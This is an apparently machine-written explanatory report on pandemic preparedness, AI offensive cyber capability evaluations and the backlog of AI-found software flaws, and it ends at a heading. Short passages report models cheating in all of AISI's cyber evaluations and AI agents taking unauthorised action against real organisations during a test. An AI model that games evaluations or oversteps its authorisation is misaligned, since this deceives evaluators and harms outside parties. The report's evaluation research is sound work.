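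The 100 Days Mission is an international effort to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of a new pandemic threat. If the world had met that target in 2020, regulators would have authorised a vaccine around 20 April, 226 days earlier than they did. With the same rollout afterwards, half the world would have had a dose by about 20 March 2021. That would have saved many lives, but it would still have been 434 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

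The 100-day target is also very hard to reach under 2020 rules. The US regulator asked manufacturers to follow at least half the volunteers in their large trials for two months after the final dose. With two doses three weeks apart, this takes about 81 days, which leaves about 19 for everything else. To meet the target, developers would have to do much of the testing before the threat appears, or regulators would have to accept less evidence at first. Accepting less evidence is easier when a new vaccine closely resembles one that millions of people have already had.

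The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat describes the target as "not yet achievable in many areas" in its fifth progress report, published in January 2026. Research funding for tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in the 2024 financial year, and the United States, Britain, Germany, France and others made larger cuts in 2025. The United States closed Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines, and a network of centres searching for antiviral drugs.

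Vaccines remain the best funded of the three. Funding for treatments fell most steeply, and most candidates are still in early development. This weakens protection in the first months of a pandemic, when a drug that already worked against a family of viruses could help patients before a vaccine was ready. A new coalition for developing treatments planned to start with two families of viruses in 2026, but had received little money.

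There has been more progress on distribution. Nine African medicines regulators now meet a World Health Organization standard for a stable, well-functioning system, and African manufacturers are expanding their capacity to make vaccines and antibodies. Both should give low-income countries a shorter wait than they faced in 2021. In May 2025 the organisation's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement, although in January 2026 they were still negotiating its rules on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits. The Secretariat thinks the systems for starting a rapid response have not been tested enough, and its mandate to monitor them ends in March 2027.

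### What can be ready beforehand

Neither a vaccine nor a specific diagnostic test for a new pathogen can be finished until the pathogen appears. Researchers can do part of the work in advance by studying related viruses. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days because scientists had spent years studying the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. Designing a vaccine against a virus from a little-studied family would take longer, and even decades of research have not produced a vaccine against HIV.

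Masks, air filters and metagenomic sequencing don't depend on knowing the pathogen, so governments can buy and install them in advance. They matter most in the period before a vaccine. If infections kept doubling every 5 days, 1,000 infections would become more than a billion in 100 days. If protective measures slowed the doubling time to 20 days, there would be 32,000. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, but the comparison shows why these measures would be needed even if a vaccine were ready in 100 days.

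Patel and colleagues calculated the cost of protecting the 16 million Americans, about one in twenty, who keep essential services such as food, water and power running. Each worker would get a reusable rubber respirator that filters both inhaled and exhaled air, so it protects other people too. Their workplaces would have portable air cleaners.

| Equipment | Quantity | Cost if ready within a year | Cost over three to five years |
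|---|---|---|---|
| Reusable respirators | 16 million | $800 million | $400 million |
| Portable air cleaners | 10 million | $1 billion | $500 million |

Preparing in a hurry would double the cost from $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, because manufacturers would have to expand quickly. The respirator figures leave out storage and replacement. Filters last two to five years and facepieces about five to ten, so replacing them is a recurring expense.

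Respirators for 5% of the population are meant to keep essential services going so that everyone else can stay at home, and would not stop an epidemic by themselves. The estimates depend on officials acting quickly and most people cooperating, which did not always happen during COVID-19. Patel and colleagues also assume a pathogen close to the worst case, so the same equipment might achieve more against a milder one.

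They know of no evidence that the United States has enough of either kind of equipment. The national stockpile sought reusable respirators in 2021, but its public information doesn't show whether it holds any now. In *Increasing Respiratory Protection for the Next Pandemic*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security expects early demand for respirators and masks to exceed both the stockpile and what factories could add. Most other countries probably have too few as well, according to *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (2025), since China and the United States make most of the world's respirators. The paper proposes fallback measures, including using equipment that private companies already own, changing shifts, and housing vital workers at their workplaces.

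Improvising defenses after an outbreak starts would probably be too slow. In *Emergency deployment of in-room air filtration systems for pandemic resilience*, Ng, Scott and colleagues (2025) estimate that even home-made air cleaners built from simple parts would take about five years to protect critical infrastructure worldwide. Developed regions could do it within a year, but a fast epidemic would be over by then.

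Masks and clean air do little against a disease that spreads through food, water or insects. Patel and colleagues also consider a third scenario, an airborne pathogen that persists in the environment, in which people would need sealed shelters and full protective suits. They recommend only prototypes and basic research for this scenario, so protection against such a pathogen has barely reached the first stage.

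Equipment of this kind might prevent some attacks as well as limit their effects. In August 2026, RAND proposed nine measures against AI-assisted biological weapons. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that RAND counts public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. An attacker who expects an outbreak to die out quickly has less reason to start one. This reasoning is plausible for a state with a military aim, but less so for somebody who would be satisfied with a small outbreak or who doesn't expect to fail.

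### How much time can AI save?

AI's most visible progress has been in design. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that attach to 14 chosen targets, an important step in developing drugs, as Axios reports. Researchers also use AI to choose which part of a virus a vaccine should imitate and to look for existing drugs that might work against a new disease. The Issues in Science and Technology article *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that these uses deserve at least as much attention as the threats.

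AI could save little design time on a vaccine for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19. If it had reduced Moderna's two days of design work to nothing and changed no later step, authorisation could have come on day 324 instead of day 326. AI could save much more time against an unfamiliar virus, for which human researchers might need months or years to find a workable design. It could also help developers choose candidates that are more likely to succeed, which would avoid repeating a long trial.

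Vaccine trials are harder to shorten. AI can help select sites, check data and prepare documents for regulators, and some of the gaps between trial stages in 2020 may have been avoidable. But AI can't make volunteers develop immunity faster, or reveal a side effect before it appears, which might take six weeks. If models could predict such results accurately enough, regulators might accept smaller or shorter trials, but only after the predictions had proved correct for many earlier vaccines.

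Making vaccines requires factories, trained staff and raw materials. AI can improve a production process and find bottlenecks in supply, but this is most useful if the factory already exists. Distribution requires refrigerators, people to give injections and people willing to receive them. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat lists supply problems and vaccine hesitancy among the remaining barriers. AI can plan deliveries, but its effect on people's willingness to accept a vaccine is uncertain, since it can also help spread false claims about one.

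AI can sort through far more data than human analysts and flag unusual patterns, which might speed up detection by days, but people still have to collect the samples and pay for sequencing. AI can also help investigators determine whether an outbreak was natural, accidental or deliberate. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says the necessary datasets, test facilities and experts must be in place before a crisis. AI can improve DNA screening software, but the new American policy will cover only federally funded buyers until Congress acts. Stockpiling respirators depends mainly on buying enough of them, which nobody has done.

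The attacker has slow steps too, such as the laboratory work that most of the novices in the trial failed to complete. But an attacker has to complete those steps only once, while defenders have to vaccinate or otherwise protect billions of people. If AI shortened the design stage by the same amount for both, the attacker would probably gain more.

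## How fast are AI systems learning to attack computer networks?

Attacking a computer network involves few of the slow physical steps that delay both sides in a pandemic. The attacker needs no laboratory, and an AI system can do much of the work directly. Developers can also train models on test systems and quickly see whether an attempt worked. For these reasons, Lohn expects some of AI's earliest and largest effects in computer security.

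### Skill measured in hours of human work

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. In each of its exercises, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained system. The length of an exercise is the time a human expert would need, not the time the model takes. From a model's results on all the exercises, AISI estimates the model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a horizon of 16 minutes.

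AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) so it can compare new and old models on equal terms.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows over a year by a factor of:

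*2^(12/d)*

A doubling time of 8 months means growth by a factor of 2.8 per year, and a doubling time of 4.7 months means a factor of 5.9. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends by a wide margin. In May 2026, AISI could not tell whether they marked a new, faster trend or a single jump.

The exact figures are uncertain. Only six exercises would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. When a model passes nearly everything, the test can show that its horizon is long but not how long. The human durations are uncertain too. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the exercises and relied on estimates for the rest, and it has few timings for the six longest, which matter most for the newest models.

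The estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more robust than the estimates of the horizons themselves. AISI recalculated the trend for models before Mythos Preview, leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Data from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons in software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months over the same period.

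But the measured speed also depends on the token limit. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the time horizon of frontier models from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the past year's trend about 60 per cent steeper, enough to shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 3. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts them off first, and newer models make better use of a larger allowance. A well-funded attacker has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, so the higher figures are more relevant to risk.

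Undetected cheating could bias the results the other way by inflating scores. In July 2026, AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### From exercises to whole networks

A real intrusion takes many different steps in sequence, and failing at one can end it. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes the first two. "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

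A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, because a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. Even a model with a 30 per cent chance on each attempt would have an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

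The model could keep trying in these tests because nobody could intervene. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. A real attacker would first have to gain access, and each later step might alert somebody. If each step had a 90 per cent chance of passing unnoticed, a 32-step attack would have only about a 3 per cent chance of going entirely unnoticed.

AISI spent five months building its next, much harder test, Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had taken control of their assigned part of the network in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports 12 completed runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6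 Astra. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released less than three months earlier. The models had to devise new techniques and build some of their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, responded by publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). As recently as June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) had concluded from a different set of simulated networks that AI systems could not yet reliably carry out whole attacks.

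### The missing defenders

Zero Energy was still easier to attack than a well-run company's network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that it had software that blocked some attacks automatically, but no people or AI systems to investigate alarms and throw the intruder out. The network was also small and had no real users. One standard protection was switched off for technical reasons, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a paying customer could get from them.

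In May AISI said it was adding active defences to its tests, but in July it still listed active defenders among the features its ranges lacked. AISI has not yet published range results showing how these models perform against a security team that responds to their attacks.

The closest substitute is a measure of how well models avoid detection. Irregular, a security company, tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and found large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in almost every area other than evasion. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent in long, multi-stage attacks, but only from 51 to 52 per cent in exercises in evading detection. If that carries over to real networks, alert defenders may still stop many attacks that succeed in a simulation without defenders.

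Irregular also gave both models 226 challenges on real software and hardware that had no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, which Irregular is reporting to those responsible for the products. Neither model solved any challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

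"Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so the apparent conflict with the result on Zero Energy, which AISI also calls hardened, may not be real. Irregular's difficulty categories are also rough, since they are predictions and both models solved a larger share of the "Hard" challenges than of the "Medium" ones. The two results relate to different parts of OpenAI's Critical threshold. AISI's result supports the claim that a model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a simple goal. Irregular's result gives less support to the other route, which requires finding and exploiting flaws in many hardened, critical systems.

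### Attacks on real organisations

Attackers are already using AI, though usually as an assistant. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tally of published reports, lists 289 attacks since the start of 2023 in which somebody stated or credibly suspected that the attackers used AI. There were 27 in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to 17 November. Of the 289 attacks, AI assisted a human in 197, did a substantial part of the work in 67 and ran the attack on its own in 25. The share in which AI did a substantial part of the work or acted on its own rose from none in 2024 to 16 per cent in 2025 and 45 per cent in 2026.

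The tally is a poor measure of how many attacks took place. Some of the rise would have appeared even if attackers had changed nothing, because investigators now look for AI more often and journalists are more willing to write about it. The evidence is firm enough to count 146 cases as confirmed, and only 57 have reports from two or more independent publishers. The tally also misses attacks, because many victims never disclose them or never learn that the attacker used AI.

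Some recent cases involve essential services. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that Switzerland's cybersecurity agency has confirmed the country's first five attacks by people using AI agents, four of which succeeded. Three of the attacks were aimed at operators of critical infrastructure and two of those succeeded, but nobody reported a major disruption, according to Industrial Cyber Brief's *Swiss agency confirms AI-assisted attacks breached critical infrastructure operators* (2026). The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) describes Microsoft's investigation of another case, in which an intruder using an AI tool reached subscriber records at an internet provider and compromised three servers within 13 minutes, leaving very little time for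 a human to read an alarm and act on it.

AISI itself caused one incident. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a routine test with internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* says the AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without authorisation. As with OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, the attack required no malicious user.

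### What would make a cyberattack catastrophic?

All these cases are serious, but none comes near a catastrophe. Lohn notes that cyberattacks have caused deaths but usually do less direct harm than nuclear or biological weapons could.

OpenAI has published two definitions of severe harm. The older document sets the threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars in losses or thousands of deaths, while the newer one sets it at $1 billion. NotPetya, malicious software that spread from Ukraine in 2017, caused losses of roughly $10 billion worldwide, which is ten times the newer threshold but far below the older one. Most countries barely noticed NotPetya, so the older definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of "catastrophe".

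To kill thousands of people, an attack would probably have to stop an essential service across a large area for a long time. In December 2015, attackers cut the power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within about six hours, largely by operating equipment by hand. Suppose an attack on power and water caused one extra death a day for every 100,000 people in a region of 10 million. That would be 100 extra deaths a day, so the outage would have to last 20 days to kill 2,000 people.

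The AISI tests provide little evidence about that kind of endurance because they measure whether a model can gain control of a system. To cause a long outage, the attacker would also have to defeat repair crews, backups and manual controls at many sites. Lohn identifies two ways AI could weaken those defences. Operators may replace manual controls with AI systems, and their staff may forget how to work without AI. And if many organisations rely on the same few AI systems to write their software or guard their networks, one weakness could expose them all at once.

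Some state-linked attackers already want access to such services. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) describes a campaign that has spread from one manufacturer's control equipment to that of several. But states usually have reasons to hold back. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents* (2026) predicts that fear of escalation will keep restraining them even as AI reduces the labour an attack requires, while criminal groups and weaker states will gain access to the technology as costs fall. Open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the frontier in AISI's mid-2026 comparison.

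### Will AI help attackers more than defenders?

Withers argues in *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, that AI may favor attackers. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run once it is written, so defenders can use it everywhere. But the most capable AI performs better when users spend more on running it. Defenders may be unable to afford it for everything they must protect, while attackers can spend heavily on a few targets.

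Suppose that a thorough AI search of one system costs $168, the same as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. An organisation with 1,000 different systems would pay $168,000 to search them all, while an attacker could pay $168 to search one. *Tipping the Scales* notes that the price of a given level of capability has been falling at least tenfold a year. At that rate, the organisation's bill would fall to $16,800 or less after a year, but by then the attacker could buy a better model.

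AISI's results support the premise that spending more buys more capability, but they also show that the advantage is limited. Performance on its first two ranges rose by about the same amount each time the token budget grew tenfold, so an attacker who spends 1,000 times as much on one system as the defender does would gain only three such increases. Defenders can also share costs, since searching a common program for vulnerabilities once can protect everyone who uses it.

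Withers's second concern is speed. Sophisticated attacks have needed months of preparation and thousands of hours of labour, which helps explain why they played only a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If AI carried out the whole attack, a state could time attacks to support an invasion, and events might move too fast for anyone to negotiate. Withers called a fully autonomous hacker speculative in September 2025, but fourteen months later GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into Zero Energy without human help. His third concern, that attackers can tolerate unreliable tools better than defenders can, applies less to a model that succeeds in 12 out of 12 attempts.

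Withers thinks AI has helped defenders on balance so far. He says he gives the dangers more space because of their consequences, not because the evidence for them is stronger.

Lohn's paper is the fullest attempt to set out both sides. It lists 44 ways AI could affect cyber conflict, sorted into five groups. The table gives some examples.

| Group | Could help defenders | Could help attackers |
|---|---|---|
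| The digital environment | Makes complex systems easier to understand | More code to protect; AI components that intruders can deceive |
| Strengthening systems in advance | Repairs insecure code; sets up standard protections | Exploits more flaws that are hard to repair |
| Attacks in progress | Investigates more alarms | More attacks at once; less need to contact the operators |
| Incentives and opportunities | Connects clues about who was responsible | Makes attacking easier for beginners |
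| Strategic effects | Prompts owners to disconnect risky systems | Makes it more certain that at least one attack succeeds |

Defenders also control their own networks, so they can run the largest models available, while an intruder's AI must either be small enough to run unnoticed on the victim's machines or communicate with the outside and risk detection. Defenders can require human approval before anyone deletes important files, which helps even against a more skilful attacker.

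Lohn regards these assessments as preliminary. One is that defensive AI might contain the problem if AI mainly helped attackers exploit known flaws, but defences could struggle if AI also found new ones. This assessment now looks especially important because GPT-6 Astra has found new flaws during Irregular's tests.

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that attackers will benefit from AI first. AI can reduce the steps and time an attack takes, while defenders still have to check alarms, coordinate teams and maintain complicated systems. In the long run, AI could favour defenders if they use it to search, repair and monitor their systems continuously. This forecast is based more on reasoning about the work than on data, because there are no widely accepted measures of how well AI performs attack or defence.

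Organisations with old systems and small budgets may not benefit from the later gains, and *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) suggests that most companies are in this group.

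## Are software flaws being fixed before attackers use them?

When AI finds a software flaw, nobody is safer until someone repairs it. Somebody has to check that the flaw is real and report it to the people who maintain the software. The maintainers then write a patch, and everyone who runs the software has to install it. Until they do, attackers can still use the flaw. AI has made discovery much faster but has done less for the later stages.

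### Where the time goes

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can fix important software before attackers have similar models. In the first month, about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws (rated high or critical) in their own software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Outsiders can't see what happened to those flaws. But Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and published counts for each stage up to 22 May.

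| Stage | Serious flaws | Who rated them serious |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 6,202 | Claude |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | Claude |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 | The people who checked them |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | Maintainers or checkers where they had given a rating, otherwise Claude |
| Patched | 75 | As for reported flaws |

These counts overlap, since a patched flaw usually appears in every earlier row too. But a row can include flaws that are missing from the one before it, because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports and Anthropic sent them 175 flaws that only Claude had rated as serious.

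The first long delay was in checking the flaws. Six outside security firms did most of this work, reproducing each flaw and reassessing its severity. By late May, the checkers had assessed only 1,752 (28 per cent) of the 6,202 flaws that Claude considered serious. They found that 1,587 were real, but that about a third of those were less serious than Claude had estimated. If the unchecked flaws are similar, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be serious.

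Reporting and repair caused further delays. Another 827 confirmed serious flaws had not yet been reported to maintainers, who had patched only 14 per cent of those they knew about. Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. That figure presumably leaves out the 455 reported flaws that still had no known patch, so the real average is probably longer. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

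Companies repairing their own code were much faster. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of its Firefox browser. The customers' flaws may have been easier to fix, but Anthropic attributes much of the difference to who owns the code. A company can assign staff to its own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

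### The backlog in November

The later figures cover flaws of every severity, so they aren't comparable with the table above. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the total reports and patches as of 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the totals as of 2 November.

| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
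| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share of reported flaws doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number without a known patch tripled to 4,458. That count includes some false reports, because 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went to maintainers without an independent check. Even so, the backlog of unrepaired flaws was growing, and in the ten-flaw example, better searching helped the attacker when too few flaws were repaired.

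Most of the possible flaws had not reached that queue. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966, and Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the whole process.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much harsher account. VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's ledger, a public list of each finding Anthropic has reported or plans to report. That was 15 more than in early September, and over the same period Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings to its total. VulnCheck also traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's entries, and found that attackers had used two of these flaws.

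Anthropic had not responded to the criticism when Poireault (2026) reported it in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, but the company's own data address part of it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two sets of figures and found that the 217 are only the ledger entries marked "fixed". The 629 include every reported flaw that Anthropic knows was later patched. Comparing either number with all 37,966 findings is also misleading, since maintainers can't fix a flaw that nobody has told them about.

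Both numbers leave out fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make privately to their own products. Some open-source maintainers also patch flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search for those patches and probably misses some.

Another reply is that disclosure takes time. By convention, researchers give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and in May most of that period remained. That argument is weaker now, because even if all 629 patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those early reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later. Some of the 967 may have been duplicates, though, and Anthropic may have missed patches for others.

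Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines duplicates as repeated findings by Anthropic itself. Their sudden rise from 2 to about 1,670 therefore suggests poor record-keeping more than discoveries by outsiders. VulnCheck, however, treats the rise as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait.

VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't security flaws and 6 were of low severity, with 9 still undecided. Anthropic's claim that 94 per cent of findings are real covers only those that outside firms reviewed, so it is weak evidence about unchecked reports like these. Each false report takes up time that a maintainer could spend on a real one. Cornelißen writes that curl now accepts reports of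 low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because of an "avalanche" of submissions.

VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, which may explain some of its sharp tone, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion. Outsiders can't settle the dispute while most of the details remain secret. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that the company was asking people to trust it. The secrecy is hard to avoid, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic's ledger includes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so outsiders can later confirm that Anthropic had recorded it.

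### How many flaws do attackers use?

Attackers appear to ignore almost all of the large backlog, which makes its size matter less. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, VulnCheck's half-yearly review (Garrity, 2026), compares the number of flaws newly known to be exploited with the number newly recorded in the public catalogue. In the first half of 2026 the ratio was 1.4 per cent, down from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023.

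The ratio fell, even though attackers were using more flaws than before, because the number of recorded flaws grew faster. Compared with the previous six months, known exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent and recorded flaws by 45 per cent, which implies that the earlier ratio was between 1.8 and 1.9 per cent.

The evidence on how quickly attackers exploit flaws is mixed. In the first half of 2026, attackers had used 23.4 per cent of the known exploited flaws on or before the day of publication, compared with 28.9 per cent in 2025. The drop is encouraging because defenders have little or no chance to patch such flaws before attackers use them. But the median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80.

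Attackers were no more likely to use flaws discovered with AI than other flaws. Of the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws that Garrity could identify, attackers had used 14, or 1.3 per cent. He concludes that AI has had a real but modest effect on exploitation, and that access to frontier models currently helps defenders more than attackers. However, his count includes only disclosed flaws, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to report it.

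Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out that public records omit flaws that people have discovered but not disclosed. These include most of Anthropic's backlog and any flaws attackers are keeping to themselves. The records also miss attacks that nobody notices. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers as decoys, and saw attackers use 61 of the half-year's 495 known exploited flaws against these decoys. Only 12 of those 61 were on the US government's list of exploited flaws.

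The 1.4 per cent will also change once attackers have had more time. It compares flaws exploited in one half-year with flaws recorded in the same half-year, and these are often not the same flaws. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 exploited flaws, or 30 per cent, had been public for more than a year before anyone saw evidence of an attack. The large number of flaws recorded in 2026 may therefore lead to attacks in 2027 or later.

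The biggest weakness of these statistics as a measure of catastrophic risk is that they count every flaw equally. A flaw in an obscure website add-on counts as much as one in software that runs most of the web. A small share of a growing total could include a flaw that matters more than all the others combined.

### The PHP emergency

Two flaws in PHP, a free programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites, became public in October 2026. The flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, could let outsiders take control of a server.

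A 2024 audit had already found one of the PHP flaws. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that work on a fix repeatedly stalled because PHP's developers knew of no way to exploit the flaw fully and worried that a repair would break other software. Then researchers at Calif, a security company, used AI to help show that the flaws were dangerous. Two other companies, including OpenAI, also reported the first flaw. Leaving the flaw unfixed seemed reasonable in 2024, but it had become unsafe even though the code had not changed. Other old projects probably have similar lists of flaws that someone once judged harmless.

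PHP released its fixes on 21 October, about ten weeks after the first of the new reports. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) told everyone running PHP to update immediately. The developers had planned to release the fixes a day later, but word had leaked. Attackers still had a small head start. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the release.

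The mass attack that many people feared did not follow. Whittaker (2026) had expected one, and in *PHP had a rough week for security* gives much of the credit to the developers, who quietly gave the largest web hosts fixes before the announcement. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that more than 22 million systems were potentially vulnerable, but that by 30 October attackers had not compromised any site running WordPress, the popular publishing software.

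By December, people were asking whether the alarm had been excessive, a question *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) discusses. The lack of a disaster is poor evidence that it was excessive, because the alarm made people install the fixes. Whittaker also thinks the world was lucky that these flaws were difficult to exploit.

Products that contain PHP fared worse. Many firewalls and other network devices include a copy of it, and their owners usually have to wait for the manufacturer to build PHP's fix into an update. *What the PHP2Shell vulnerability means for Fortinet, Cisco and Palo Alto customers* (Zorz, 2026) reported that on 22 October, Palo Alto Networks had no fix for its affected firewall software, and Fortinet and Cisco were still checking their products. Attackers began breaking into Palo Alto firewalls the next day. Two of the affected machines belonged to an organisation affiliated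 with the US government, according to *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026).

Check Point, another manufacturer, had a fix ready on 23 October, only two days after PHP's, but some customers had not installed it a week later. Industrial Cyber Brief's *From VPN portal to wiped hypervisor* (2026) reports that attackers struck on 30 October and compromised a couple of dozen devices that lacked the fix. They then destroyed data in some cases. The attackers also used a second flaw, for which Check Point had no fix until 12 November.

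Other manufacturers took much longer. By early November, 15 of the 55 that the security company Eclypsium was tracking had fixed every affected product line. On 20 November, 30 days after PHP's release, fixes were still partial or missing at seven large companies, including Siemens and HP, according to ThreatRoundup's *Your Firewall's Worst Bugs Aren't Even Its Vendor's Code* (2026). By then PHP had found that one of its October fixes was incomplete. It released another on 19 November, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026), so manufacturers and owners had to start again.

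These attacks were serious but far from catastrophic, and the length of exposure varied widely. Sites at large web hosts may have been protected before the public announcement, but some owners of network devices were still waiting for protection a month later.

### Why some organisations fall behind

A small organisation may have nobody responsible for installing patches, and it may not even know that it is affected by a flaw. Between mid-October and mid-November, Eclypsium examined 38 security notices from equipment makers about flaws that attackers were already using. In 33 of them, the flaw was in a component that someone else had written, such as PHP, so a clinic may depend on PHP without knowing it.

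Old software makes patching harder. PHP's October release covered four recent versions, and *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) found that many servers were running outdated ones. Their owners might have to move to a newer version first, which can break an old website. Organisations that must avoid outages also need to test a patch before installing it, and those with small budgets may have no spare system for testing.

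Organisations across the economy are also slow to install patches. The credit-rating company Moody's found that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026. That is slightly longer than the 80-day median between publication and known exploitation. The two figures come from different data and may not count from the same date, but they suggest that attacks often begin before a typical organisation has finished patching. Anthropic also attributes a large share of real-world harm to published flaws that owners have patched on only some devices.

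There is also a shortage of people to write the patches. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that a small group of volunteers and contractors handles PHP's security with limited time. Whittaker notes that PHP is receiving more reports but has about the same number of contributors. In August, Anthropic committed $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). The credits can pay for AI to check reports and draft patches, but not directly for more maintainers.

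An organisation with little money is often safest when someone else maintains its software. A small shop whose website sits with a large host may have had the PHP fix before the flaw was public, while a richer company with its own firewall had to wait for the manufacturer's update and then install it. Anthropic also recommends basic precautions that don't depend on any particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login and keeping detailed activity logs. These can limit an intrusion before a patch arrives, but somebody still has to set them up and read the logs.

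### Will repair catch up?

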